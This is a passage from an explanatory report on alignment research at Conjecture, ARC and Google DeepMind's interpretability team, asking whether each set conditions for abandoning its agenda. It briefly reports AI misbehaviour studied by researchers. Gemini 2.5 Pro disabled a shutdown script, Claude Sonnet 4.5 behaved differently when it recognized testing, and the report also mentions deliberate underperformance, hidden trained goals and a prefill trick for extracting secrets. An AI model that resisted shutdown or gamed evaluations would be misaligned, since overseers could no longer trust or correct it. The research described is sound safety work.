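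| 4 | Teaching a model selected facts and checking what it learns from them | Speculative, with the most ambitious version too expensive |
| 5 | Cognitive emulation | Some work done, but few details published |

Leahy and Alfour illustrate phase 3 with Voyager, an experiment in which GPT-4 played the video game *Minecraft* by writing short programs that people could read and that it could reuse in later programs. Early programs did sensible things such as making a chest, but later ones were narrow and repetitive, including a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. A person could understand each program but might struggle to oversee thousands of them. Conjecture would have to solve that problem before it could build large systems this way.

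The roadmap has no dates and no conditions under which Conjecture would abandon a phase. Leahy and Alfour call it a sketch that will change. An outsider can still check whether the company released improved versions of Tactics and CTAC, since these are meant for public use, and whether it published anything on the later phases.

The early evidence fits phase 1. Conjecture had previously released Verbalize, a transcription service, and in December 2024 it was promoting Tactics. In an April 2025 copy of Conjecture's home page, the latest articles besides the roadmap are two tutorials from December 2024, one for a text-based game and one for a simple web app.

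There is little to check after that. Conjecture's research page, *Ensuring a good future with advanced AI systems*, still presents cognitive emulation as the company's agenda but lists nothing newer than the roadmap. The company had at least 22 staff in mid-2023, but there seems to be no reliable public count for 2025 or 2026.

The lack of research papers is weak evidence that work stopped, because Conjecture has a policy of keeping potentially dangerous findings secret. The lack of product news is somewhat stronger evidence, since a company that wants customers has good reason to announce new versions. But Conjecture may have announced them elsewhere, or its web pages may be out of date. The public record shows that Conjecture started on the roadmap but not how far it got.

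### The critique of Conjecture

The same series covered Conjecture in June 2023. The critics drew on the company's posts and retrospective, staff numbers from LinkedIn, and conversations with people in the field. They judged that its public research, even taken together, would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than for a full conference paper. They also thought the company had hired too many people before finding a promising direction and lacked a clear plan for reconciling safety with its investors' interest in profit. They advised funders to withhold funding until it had dealt with these problems.

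The critics also accused Conjecture of describing itself differently to investors and to people in AI safety, but they relied on unnamed sources, so readers can't properly assess the accusation. Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It also claimed that most of the content came from confidential discussions with funders in August 2022. The critics said more than 90 percent was based on public information and their own impressions.

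Conjecture's reply contained one useful proposal, that every AI organization answer a questionnaire about its plans. If the questionnaire included a question about what would make each organization change course, outsiders would have much of the information they now have to piece together from web pages.

The researcher who defended Conjecture raised much the same objection as Steinhardt. He said that most of Conjecture's early projects were bound to disappoint because it was looking for rare, large successes. He thought outsiders should judge how it chose and dropped projects as well as the results. He also said that its early interpretability work, including the sparse autoencoders, had led several independent researchers to change direction, which suggests that the critics undervalued that work.

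The critics asked him how much money and staff an organization should have before anyone could expect results, given that Conjecture already had $10 million and about 20 people. He did not name a figure. Without one, a funder can't tell a lab that has been unlucky so far from one that will never succeed.

### Why the two disputes differed

Both sides of the argument about Redwood agreed that the classifier had fallen short, but they disagreed about why and about whether anyone could have predicted it. In the argument about Conjecture, the two sides disagreed about what counted as failure. The critics compared Conjecture's posts with workshop papers, while its defender said that Conjecture had never meant the posts to meet that standard. Conjecture accepted that its output had been weak, but it had not said beforehand what good output would look like.

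Redwood's standard let critics cite its failure to meet that standard, but it also made the dispute more useful to other researchers, who could learn which training choices to avoid. Conjecture's staff may have learned just as much from their early projects, but outsiders can't easily tell which results persuaded the organization to change direction.

Conjecture could still set an exit condition for cognitive emulation. After the 2023 announcement, a reader asked whether such a system could compete with ordinary language models and, if not, how it would come to be used. Conjecture could choose a set of office tasks, state how close its system must come to an ordinary model's performance and at what cost, and set a date for an outside test. If the system missed that target, the company would either drop the agenda or explain why anyone would use a slower, less capable system if no law required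 it.

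## Alignment Research Center: a long theoretical bet under review

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works mainly on theory, so it can go years without a result that shows whether its approach works, whereas Redwood and Conjecture could try their early ideas on working models within weeks. Paul Christiano founded ARC after leading alignment research at OpenAI. He later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, and in 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director.

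### Explanations for a computer to read

ARC's agenda grew out of a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates it with a model that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict that everything will look fine, even though its internal activity reflects the burglary. The bank would want to extract that information.

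ARC hopes to do this with a formal explanation of why a network behaves as it does. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read, because ARC intends it for a computer. Most interpretability researchers look for an account that people can at least partly understand. A program would use ARC's explanation to estimate how often the network does something, such as causing a catastrophe, without waiting for it to happen in a test. Developers could then train the network to lower the estimate.

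The program would estimate how likely outcomes are rather than report that a model is lying. In the discussion below Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC replied with the example of a chess network that plays badly on purpose in certain situations. Its estimated chance of winning would fall in those games, because the explanation would include whatever makes it play badly. For a more powerful system, developers could ask how likely an investigator would be to find something horribly wrong with a particular incident. ARC conceded that this would miss a takeover that no investigation could detect.

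### The tractability condition

In a September 2025 copy of its website, the Alignment Research Center said it expected to focus on similar theoretical problems until it became "more pessimistic about tractability" or grew enough to "branch out into other areas", and only the first of these conditions is about failure.

This has at most two of the five parts of an exit condition, a trigger and an action. The trigger is a state of mind, which outsiders can't observe, and "more pessimistic" has no threshold. There is no date, and ARC itself would presumably decide. The action is only implied. ARC would stop concentrating on theory but might do almost anything instead.

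The second half is easier to observe but is weak evidence about the research. ARC had already branched out once. The evaluator METR began as a project called ARC Evals, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*, and later became independent. In June 2026, ARC still described its current work as theoretical research on formal explanations of how networks behave.

ARC has a strict rule for rejecting individual methods but no comparable rule for its agenda as a whole. It rejects an algorithm if its researchers can think of any plausible way it would eventually break down, so they can discard most ideas on paper. ARC acknowledges that this rule may cause it to miss methods that would work on real networks.

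Outsiders can still see a theoretical agenda fail if the organization publishes the assumptions it depends on. They may find a counterexample, or notice that a problem the theory ought to handle has gone unsolved for years. MIRI's donors could do neither, because its 2017 programme was secret. ARC has published its main assumptions and many of its unsolved problems.

### The no-coincidence principle

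One of those assumptions is the no-coincidence principle, which holds that when a mathematical pattern is too striking to be chance, there is a reason for it that someone could state. An Alignment Research Center post connects the idea with the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians sometimes believe unproved statements are likely to be true.

Twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers two apart, such as 11 and 13, are a good example. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but there is a simple reason to expect it. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If a number's being prime doesn't affect the chance that the number two above it is prime, about one number in 190 should start a pair. For larger numbers, that chance shrinks so slowly that the pairs should never run out. The argument is crude and could be wrong, but if the pairs did run out,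 most mathematicians would expect to find out why.

ARC applies the same reasoning to neural networks. If a network gives the right answer far more often than its structure would suggest, something in the network must account for it. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that ARC's approach can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour has an explanation, and that counterexamples could be obstacles. ARC's estimates would miss a behaviour that had no explanation, and that behaviour could be harmful.

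ARC already faces one possible counterexample, the Hadamard conjecture. It says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with plus and minus ones, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, reported that he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to hope that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

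ARC can always give that second answer, which makes the principle hard to refute. To show that no short explanation exists, a critic would need an agreed language for writing explanations, and ARC hasn't managed to create one.

Even if every behaviour has an explanation, it may be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from its code, in any reasonable time, than from running it. ARC could not analyse a network scrambled in this way. Its solution is to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This creates a problem if a company keeps building on an old model, since ARC would have missed the original training. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, this could be fatal to the approach, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

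### The matching sampling principle

People usually estimate how often a network does something by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and counting. In 2025 ARC began using sampling as the standard its own methods had to meet. *Competing with sampling* presents ARC's matching sampling principle, the claim that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computing.

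ARC gives the example of a program that takes 100 bits and outputs yes or no. A rough analysis suggests it will output yes half the time, but the true figure is about 49 percent. Suppose the explanation shows that only the first 10 bits affect the output. There are 1,024 combinations of those bits, so an estimator with enough time can check them all. If it has time to check only 512, it counts the outputs for those and assumes the rest split evenly between yes and no.

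If the answers have no further pattern, the typical errors are roughly these:

| Number of inputs the estimator can run | Error of sampling, in percentage points | Error with the explanation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

The advantage at 512 is modest, which is why ARC claims only to match sampling in general, but it can be enormous for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million. Sampling would need about a billion billion runs to see one catastrophe. An estimator that uses this independence can measure each failure separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the estimated probabilities.

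An explanation could simply contain the right answer, so ARC closed this loophole in the final version of the principle by testing the estimator on questions chosen at random from a large set. The principle also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", meaning that the estimator must never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles the behaviour it has checked. If it runs the network on 100 inputs and the network outputs yes for all of them, it can count those 100 but can't conclude anything about the others unless the explanation provides a reason.

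This is a clearer test than the tractability condition because anyone can compare two errors for the same amount of computation. ARC admits that it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough. The new principle provides one for each kind of network, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so it must judge for itself whether a method qualifies. Failure on one kind of network wouldn't refute the principle, since ARC might have missed a suitable estimator.

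### Results on untrained networks

In May 2026 ARC published a detailed test on multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network in which each layer feeds the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) filled these networks with random numbers and estimated their average output without running any inputs through them. Their method starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and how strongly pairs of values vary together. It uses these to calculate the same statistics for the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. Tracking more complicated statistics makes the method slower but usually more accurate.

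On networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. Wu and colleagues proved, for a somewhat simplified class of networks, that their method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough. They don't know whether any such method can keep up with sampling as networks get deeper.

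The results on rare events are closer to what ARC ultimately wants. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30 percent, using about as much computing as it takes to draw 5,695 samples. Drawing that many samples would almost always find no cases.

These are good results, but they test the easier half of the agenda. A random network has learned nothing, so the estimator needs no explanation, and the experiment can't show whether ARC can find one. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this was because their guarantees apply only while the weights are still random. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a solution, on networks with one trained layer.

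ARC has let outsiders take part in this work. It launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped fund the May paper, and Irving, whose organization Resolution is interested in similar theory, commented on a draft.

### The "Obstacles" critique

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the agenda. With ARC's support, he then published a series of posts in 2025 on the agenda's obstacles. He wrote that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, while he gave it about zero. His growing pessimism about tractability matches ARC's condition, but the condition doesn't specify whose pessimism counts.

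His best argument concerns facts that a network has picked up from its training data. A language model will usually produce "Obama" after "Barack". The full reason lies in American political history, and no analysis of the network could recover it. ARC therefore has to accept some facts without explaining them. But if it can accept that "Obama" follows "Barack", it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as a fact about the data, and then the explanation would miss the deception it was meant to reveal.

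Trying to explain everything has the opposite problem. A network may have learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. A program looking for the best explanation might use all its compute deriving gravity, which the network never learned, before it got to anything dangerous. Matolcsi saw no good plan for directing the search towards what mattered. ARC had already listed both problems among its open questions, but he thought it kept postponing them.

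ARC first answered that explaining networks in purely mathematical settings would be valuable even without the rest of the plan. Someone at ARC later conceded, after discussing it with others, that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of learned facts. ARC still preferred to develop a theory of explanation first, because the problem would then be easier to state precisely.

Christiano gave a bolder answer after he returned in 2026. In an entirely mathematical system, such as a chess network playing a known opponent, he now expects ARC to explain everything, including why losing a queen leads to losing games. Facts may go unexplained only where the data come from the outside world, and ARC would prefer those facts to be simple. An explanation could assume "Obama follows Barack", but it shouldn't need to assume "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated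 as the model itself. He also thinks ARC no longer has to decide what to explain first, because one explanation roughly as large as the network should cover all the structure it has learned.

This answers Matolcsi's argument in theory, but it makes the first step much harder. ARC now has to explain all of a network's learned structure, which it has not yet done for any interesting trained network. Christiano considers the change an improvement because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling something an unexplainable fact. He is right that this makes the agenda easier to test.

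Matolcsi had suggested his own test. He would be extremely impressed, and more hopeful about larger networks, if ARC found one method that could explain several small networks trained on different mathematical tasks. If the method worked for only one task, he would want to look at the details before changing his mind much.

### The 2026 restatement

By mid-2026 the agenda had changed enough for ARC to publish a new account of it, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. In it, ARC researcher Mike Winer, speaking only for himself, explains that ARC would monitor a network's training, turn the structure it found into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, and train the network to reduce that chance.

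Winer acknowledges that little of this exists yet. The estimators for random networks are the most advanced part. Work on describing learned structure is full of "half-baked thoughts", and he says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on real-world data, though he thinks it has recently reduced that problem to manageable technical questions.

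He thinks the most neglected part is deciding what a model should be aligned to. A reader of Christiano's announcement made a related objection, that nobody can tell from a network's computation alone whether its behaviour is what people want, because this also depends on the people and the situation. ARC's methods might therefore measure a danger accurately, but only after someone else has defined it.

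Mechanistic anomaly detection, another part of the original plan, is mostly on hold. It would flag cases in which a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, such as when a diamond looks safe only because someone has hacked the camera. Winer says he can't begin to explain how it would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. He calls it optional, so abandoning it wouldn't end the agenda.

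### Christiano's six months

Christiano announced his return around August 2026, though his home page already gave his new title on 22 July. He wrote that advancing ARC's research agenda would be his main focus for the next six months, which end in about February 2027. He did not promise to stop then, or to publish a review.

He describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 percent. He still considers the work a good use of his time because he sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and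 he thinks ARC has the most promising single backup plan.

He also wrote that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out "within the next 6-12 months", roughly February to August 2027. ARC added in a comment that it is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself.

| Statement | Trigger | Threshold | Date | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
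| ARC's website, 2025 | Pessimism about tractability | None | None | ARC, by implication | Stop concentrating on theory, by implication |
| Winer's restatement, 2026 | No good toy examples of structure | None | None | Not stated | None beyond alarm |
| Christiano's announcement, 2026 | Failure of the technical bet | None | Perhaps February to August 2027 | Not stated | None |
| ARC's reply to comments, 2026 | A method scales worse than training | The scaling of training | None | ARC, by implication | Give up that method |

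Christiano's forecast is the first of these with a date. It predicts when ARC might learn that it has failed but doesn't define failure. This omission is particularly important given his 10 percent estimate. Since he already expects ARC to fall short of its most ambitious goals, outsiders would learn almost nothing from a lack of final success by 2027.

An intermediate result would be more informative. ARC wrote in its reply that explaining the AlgZoo models, a collection of very small trained networks, would be "a huge milestone". Suppose an agenda that will succeed has a 60 percent chance of reaching that milestone by August 2027, and one that will fail has a 10 percent chance. If ARC misses it, Christiano's 10 percent estimate of success should fall to about 5 percent. He might reasonably continue at 5 percent, given how much he thinks is at stake, but he hasn't said how low his estimate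 would have to be for him to work on something else.

Someone would also have to judge whether ARC had reached the milestone. One reader claimed in the comments to have already explained several AlgZoo models, including one with 432 parameters, but kept his code private. ARC says it has a fairly precise idea of what it means by "explain", so it could publish the required accuracy and computing budget so that outsiders could check any claim, including ARC's own.

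In September Christiano joined the board and safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less precisely that he was joining both boards. He also works one day a week for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is consistent with his announcement, which said that he would keep advising governments and AI developers and might do more of it later. But it leaves less time for ARC during the six months he set aside.

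ARC's hiring so far matches what Christiano said. It paused hiring in January 2024, according to an old ARC notice, but when he returned it advertised for a chief of staff and for someone to lead the automation of its research. He expected ARC to grow rapidly and to open another hiring round for researchers within a few months. Its publications are less informative, since the May paper came out before his return and an autumn copy of its blog has nothing newer than Winer's post. Two or three months is too short for new theory to appear, so the lack of newer work is hardly evidence against him.

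## Google DeepMind's interpretability team: a method tested and given lower priority

ARC has not yet fully explained any interesting trained network. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by contrast, had a method that ran on large models and produced results that looked meaningful, but the team didn't know whether the results were useful. In early 2025 it compared this method, its main one, with a much simpler method on a practical task, and the simpler method performed better. The team published the result, gave its main method lower priority and later that year announced a new strategy.

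### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every word into a list of thousands of numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Conjecture also worked on, rewrite the list as a few active features. Researchers hope each feature matches one concept, such as online scams.

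An SAE in the team's latest collection has between about 16,000 and a million features to choose from, and typically uses 10 to 150 of them at a time. It then tries to rebuild the original list from those features alone. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give a basic training formula that adds up two penalties:

error in the rebuilt list + λ × number of active features

Training minimizes this total. The researchers choose λ, which sets the penalty for each extra feature. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually from the passages that activate it.

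If SAEs worked well enough, researchers could read a model's concepts directly, and much other interpretability work would become far easier. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for two of its Gemma 2 models, hoping to enable "more ambitious interpretability research".

### A measure with no stopping point

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It mainly judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of features. The team could use this measure to compare SAEs, but not to tell whether any of them was good enough.

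Suppose an SAE rebuilds the list with 20 percent error using 50 features, and a new design reduces the error to 15 percent. That is progress, but researchers can't tell from either figure whether the SAE would help them catch a model lying. Zero error would be fantastic, but the team thought it highly unrealistic. The team had a measure for an exit condition but no threshold, so it could keep improving the score indefinitely.

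An SAE can also get a better score by learning the wrong features. If a network has separate concepts for French and for food, an SAE might learn one feature for French text about food. It then needs one active feature where an accurate description needs two, so its score improves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

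### The harmful-intent test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of the team published a different kind of test in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, they should already let researchers do something new. The team chose the task of detecting harmful user requests because success could be measured objectively and they thought SAEs might have an advantage.

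The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's list by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means "harmful". Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. The SAE version did the same with one or a few SAE features instead of the whole list.

The team predicted that the SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses thousands of numbers can learn accidental patterns in its training data, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless examples. This should happen less with a probe that can use only a few meaningful features.

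The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, which are tricks, such as asking a model to play a role, for getting it to answer a harmful request. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. A separate set of 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used different tricks, including harmless requests to repeat a text in capitals. All the probes read the internal activity of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters.

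The score is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original list | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit the training prompts | Worse than the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
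| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the list as rebuilt by an SAE | About 0.002 lower than on the original | 0.04 to 0.05 lower than on the original |

The prediction failed. Probes with about 20 SAE features learned the familiar prompts almost perfectly but did worse on the unfamiliar ones, while the linear probe did well on both.

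The last row shows part of the reason. On unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe ranked roughly one pair in 20 in the wrong order when the team gave it the rebuilt list, compared with about one in 1,000 with the original list. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed, and the results on familiar prompts showed almost no sign of this.

The team also checked whether its SAEs were poor. The original ones had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the team trained them further on chats. This closed only about half the gap.

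### The decision to do less SAE research

The team called these results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a pivot. Other researchers had also reported poor results for SAEs, including when used to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets and found that they did not consistently beat simpler methods.

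That study is not fully independent evidence, because Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But neither group seems to have been looking for a failure. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says the researchers behind the wider study "really wanted SAEs to win". They had several promising results that disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare with.

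The DeepMind team then gave lower priority to fundamental SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool. The team said it could imagine returning to that research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the main flaws. It did not say how much progress would be enough.

The team doesn't appear to have published an exit condition before the test, so this was an unannounced-condition pivot. The results may also have confirmed a view Nanda already held. The MATS profile *Neel Nanda* says he had been growing more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024.

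Even so, the decision is easier to check than MIRI's in 2020, because the DeepMind team published a prediction, a competing method and scores, whereas MIRI's leaders said they had lost hope. The DeepMind team also did not keep defending a method in which it had invested heavily.

### Was the test fair to SAEs?

One objection is that the team tested SAEs on a task for which they are not especially suited. A linear probe is trained on labelled examples of what it has to detect, whereas an SAE finds features without labels, so SAEs may be most useful for revealing things nobody expected.

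The team largely agrees. In its later strategy document, it called SAEs a powerful tool for this sort of discovery, but said that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset. It had chosen the harmful-intent task because it expected SAEs to have an advantage there, so the failed prediction is still evidence against its earlier understanding of them.

More seriously, the team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE would have won. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a perfect SAE could have failed the same test. Or current SAEs may miss the right concepts or learn them badly, and better training might fix that. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were partly true. Their test is good evidence that the SAEs of 2025 were a poor choice for this job, but weaker evidence about how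 good SAEs could become.

SAEs also helped the team clean its data, which probably improved the linear probe's score on unfamiliar prompts. The team noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. It removed this difference and other giveaways before the comparison. The team acknowledged that doing so slightly disadvantaged SAEs, but pointed out that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws in data by simpler means.

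Some evidence favours SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology. In another experiment, researchers used SAEs to help find a goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. But the DeepMind team noted that these researchers could search a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, and that some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents.

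### The pragmatic strategy

In early December 2025, the team, which had already given SAEs lower priority, changed the direction of its whole programme. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would instead work on problems where it could measure progress with current models. The main reasons it gave were that ambitious interpretability had progressed less than it had hoped and that newer models had begun to behave in ways worth studying directly.

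Each project should have a "North Star", a larger goal that would help advanced AI go well. Because this goal usually concerns future models, researchers also need a proxy task they can carry out now to measure progress towards it. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero because the model often recognized that it was being tested. The North Star was to stop models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task was to suppress Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

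Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and used the difference to make the model less aware that it was being tested. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did not work better than this simple technique. The DeepMind team noted that the change might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, but didn't think it had.

Part of the strategy is to try the simplest methods first. The team had once investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without using tools to look inside it.

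### Two weeks to find a proxy task

The strategy includes an exit rule for projects that start from curiosity and have no proxy task yet. Researchers choose a time box in advance, aiming for two weeks. At the end they look for a proxy task that would test their findings, which can be as simple as predicting how a change to a prompt will affect the model. If they can't find one, they should move on. They can extend the time box once, for another fixed period.

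This is one of the clearest exit rules any alignment team has published. It has a trigger, a deadline and an action, and the team recommends discussing the decision with someone outside the project.

The trigger is easier to avoid than it first appears, though. Researchers may choose the proxy task after seeing their results, so they can look for one that their findings are bound to pass. The team limits this by asking for evidence that makes sense outside interpretability, such as a change in the model's behaviour. But in an appendix it says that readers can treat the deadline as a "check in" and continue if they see signs of progress or still have ideas, as researchers who like their project nearly always will.

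A strict version of the rule could also end useful projects too soon. A project under Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team behind the Sonnet work, spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern of activity linked to the model's "assistant" personality. A limit of two weeks plus a short extension might have ended it before then. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can relax the rule because the group has excellent judgement and early access to new models. DeepMind's researchers also have access to their company's newest models, so part of that reasoning could apply to them.

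Outsiders can't tell how often the team follows its rule, because they mostly see the projects it continued. The team could publish a yearly count of how many explorations it started, extended and dropped, without revealing anything confidential about them.

### What would end the strategy itself

The team did not set a similar condition for its new strategy. It listed two beliefs behind the strategy: that its main priority is making advanced AI go well, and that its work should pay off within about ten years. But it also said that it would take roughly the same approach if it had different goals, and that quick feedback would still be useful if advanced AI were 20 years away. Evidence against either belief would therefore probably not change the approach much.

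The strategy depends more on proxy tasks being a good guide to future models. The team accepts that these tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector might score well by catching models that openly plan to lie, but miss more careful ones. The team tells researchers to replace a proxy task that stops tracking the North Star, but doesn't say what to do if most proxy tasks turn out to be misleading.

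One commenter gave an example of how this might happen. Forcing a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" has been one of the best ways to extract secrets from current models, but the commenter expected it to work less well as models become more capable and learn to recognize the trick.

The team could turn this worry into an exit condition. It could record the best method for each of ten proxy tasks in 2026, repeat the tests on the leading models of 2028, and reconsider the strategy if fewer than five of those methods still worked. The threshold of five is arbitrary, but the team would find it hard to dismiss a poor result.

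### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after announcing the strategy, the team released another large collection of SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the collection as the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

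The team released a new collection of SAEs even though it had given lower priority to fundamental research on such tools. It explained in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it still hoped the collection would be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues added that many researchers were using SAEs to study how models behave and that the first collection had led to good work, but they were less excited about inventing new kinds of SAE.

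These reasons are consistent with the March decision, in which the team never called SAEs useless. Outside researchers often can't afford to train such a collection themselves, and they may use it for the kind of discovery SAEs are best at. Much of the work was also probably finished before the team published its new strategy, which would help explain the timing. The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, although it cites a paper from October.

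The evaluation fits less well. In March the team had urged researchers to focus much less on the trade-off between accuracy and the number of features. The technical paper still reports that trade-off first, while noting that there is no agreed way to measure an SAE's quality. It lists comparisons with simple methods on practical tasks as an open problem for others. By its own standards, the team released a very resource-intensive tool without first showing what it could do better than a simple method.

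Outsiders can't tell how much the collection took away from other work. McDougall did most of the work on the collection with support from colleagues, which suggests it took modest staff time, but it clearly required substantial computing and storage.

### The team's work in 2026

If the team followed its strategy, its 2026 publications should be mostly about the behaviour of real models, with little on new kinds of SAE. The available record supports this. A list of papers by Conmy, a member of the team, includes *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* from January. The paper is a natural next step from the March test, after which the team had suggested using linear probes to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

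The team has also published a series of informal updates. The second, listed on a page of team member Engels's posts, describes simple AI agents that find differences in how two models behave. The third, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, reports that most of Gemini's safety-related traits seem to come from its initial training on text and from supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers. The researchers had expected other training stages to matter more. The fourth, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, investigates why removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data often works poorly.

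Nanda has also kept working on tools for looking inside models. In 2026 he and his collaborators introduced the R-lens, a modified version of an existing tool that gives clearer readings of a model's earlier layers. This work is compatible with the strategy, which encourages new methods when simpler ones have failed on a proxy task.

The record doesn't show why the team chose this work. Google sells access to Gemini, so it would want better monitoring of Gemini whatever its interpretability researchers believed. The team denies that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google, and says that it has a lot of freedom and that people outside the company had argued for the same approach. That may well be true, but the team would be about equally likely to publish papers about Gemini whether or not it had changed direction for that reason.

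The team's name is even weaker evidence, because the team seems to have used two names for years. It called itself the mechanistic interpretability team in its December strategy and the "Language Model Interpretability team" in its 2026 updates. Dropping "mechanistic", the word associated with reverse-engineering, could suggest that it had also dropped the old goal, but AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, had already called it the language model interpretability team almost three years before those updates. The team also wrote in the strategy that it didn't particularly care which name people used.

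### Did the team give up too early?

Some readers thought the change was overdue. In the comments on the strategy, one long-standing sceptic called the disappointing results "entirely foreseeable", but thanked Nanda for announcing the pivot, since most people change direction quietly.

Others worried that the team had abandoned something important. A commenter called Richard argued that researchers can almost never say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful. He gave the example of Newton, who could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world and might not have developed it if he had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Richard thought much of the AI safety field had given up on understanding intelligence, but later said he was not mainly criticizing this team.

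Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's wider AI safety and alignment team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. He thought such work could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that it would.

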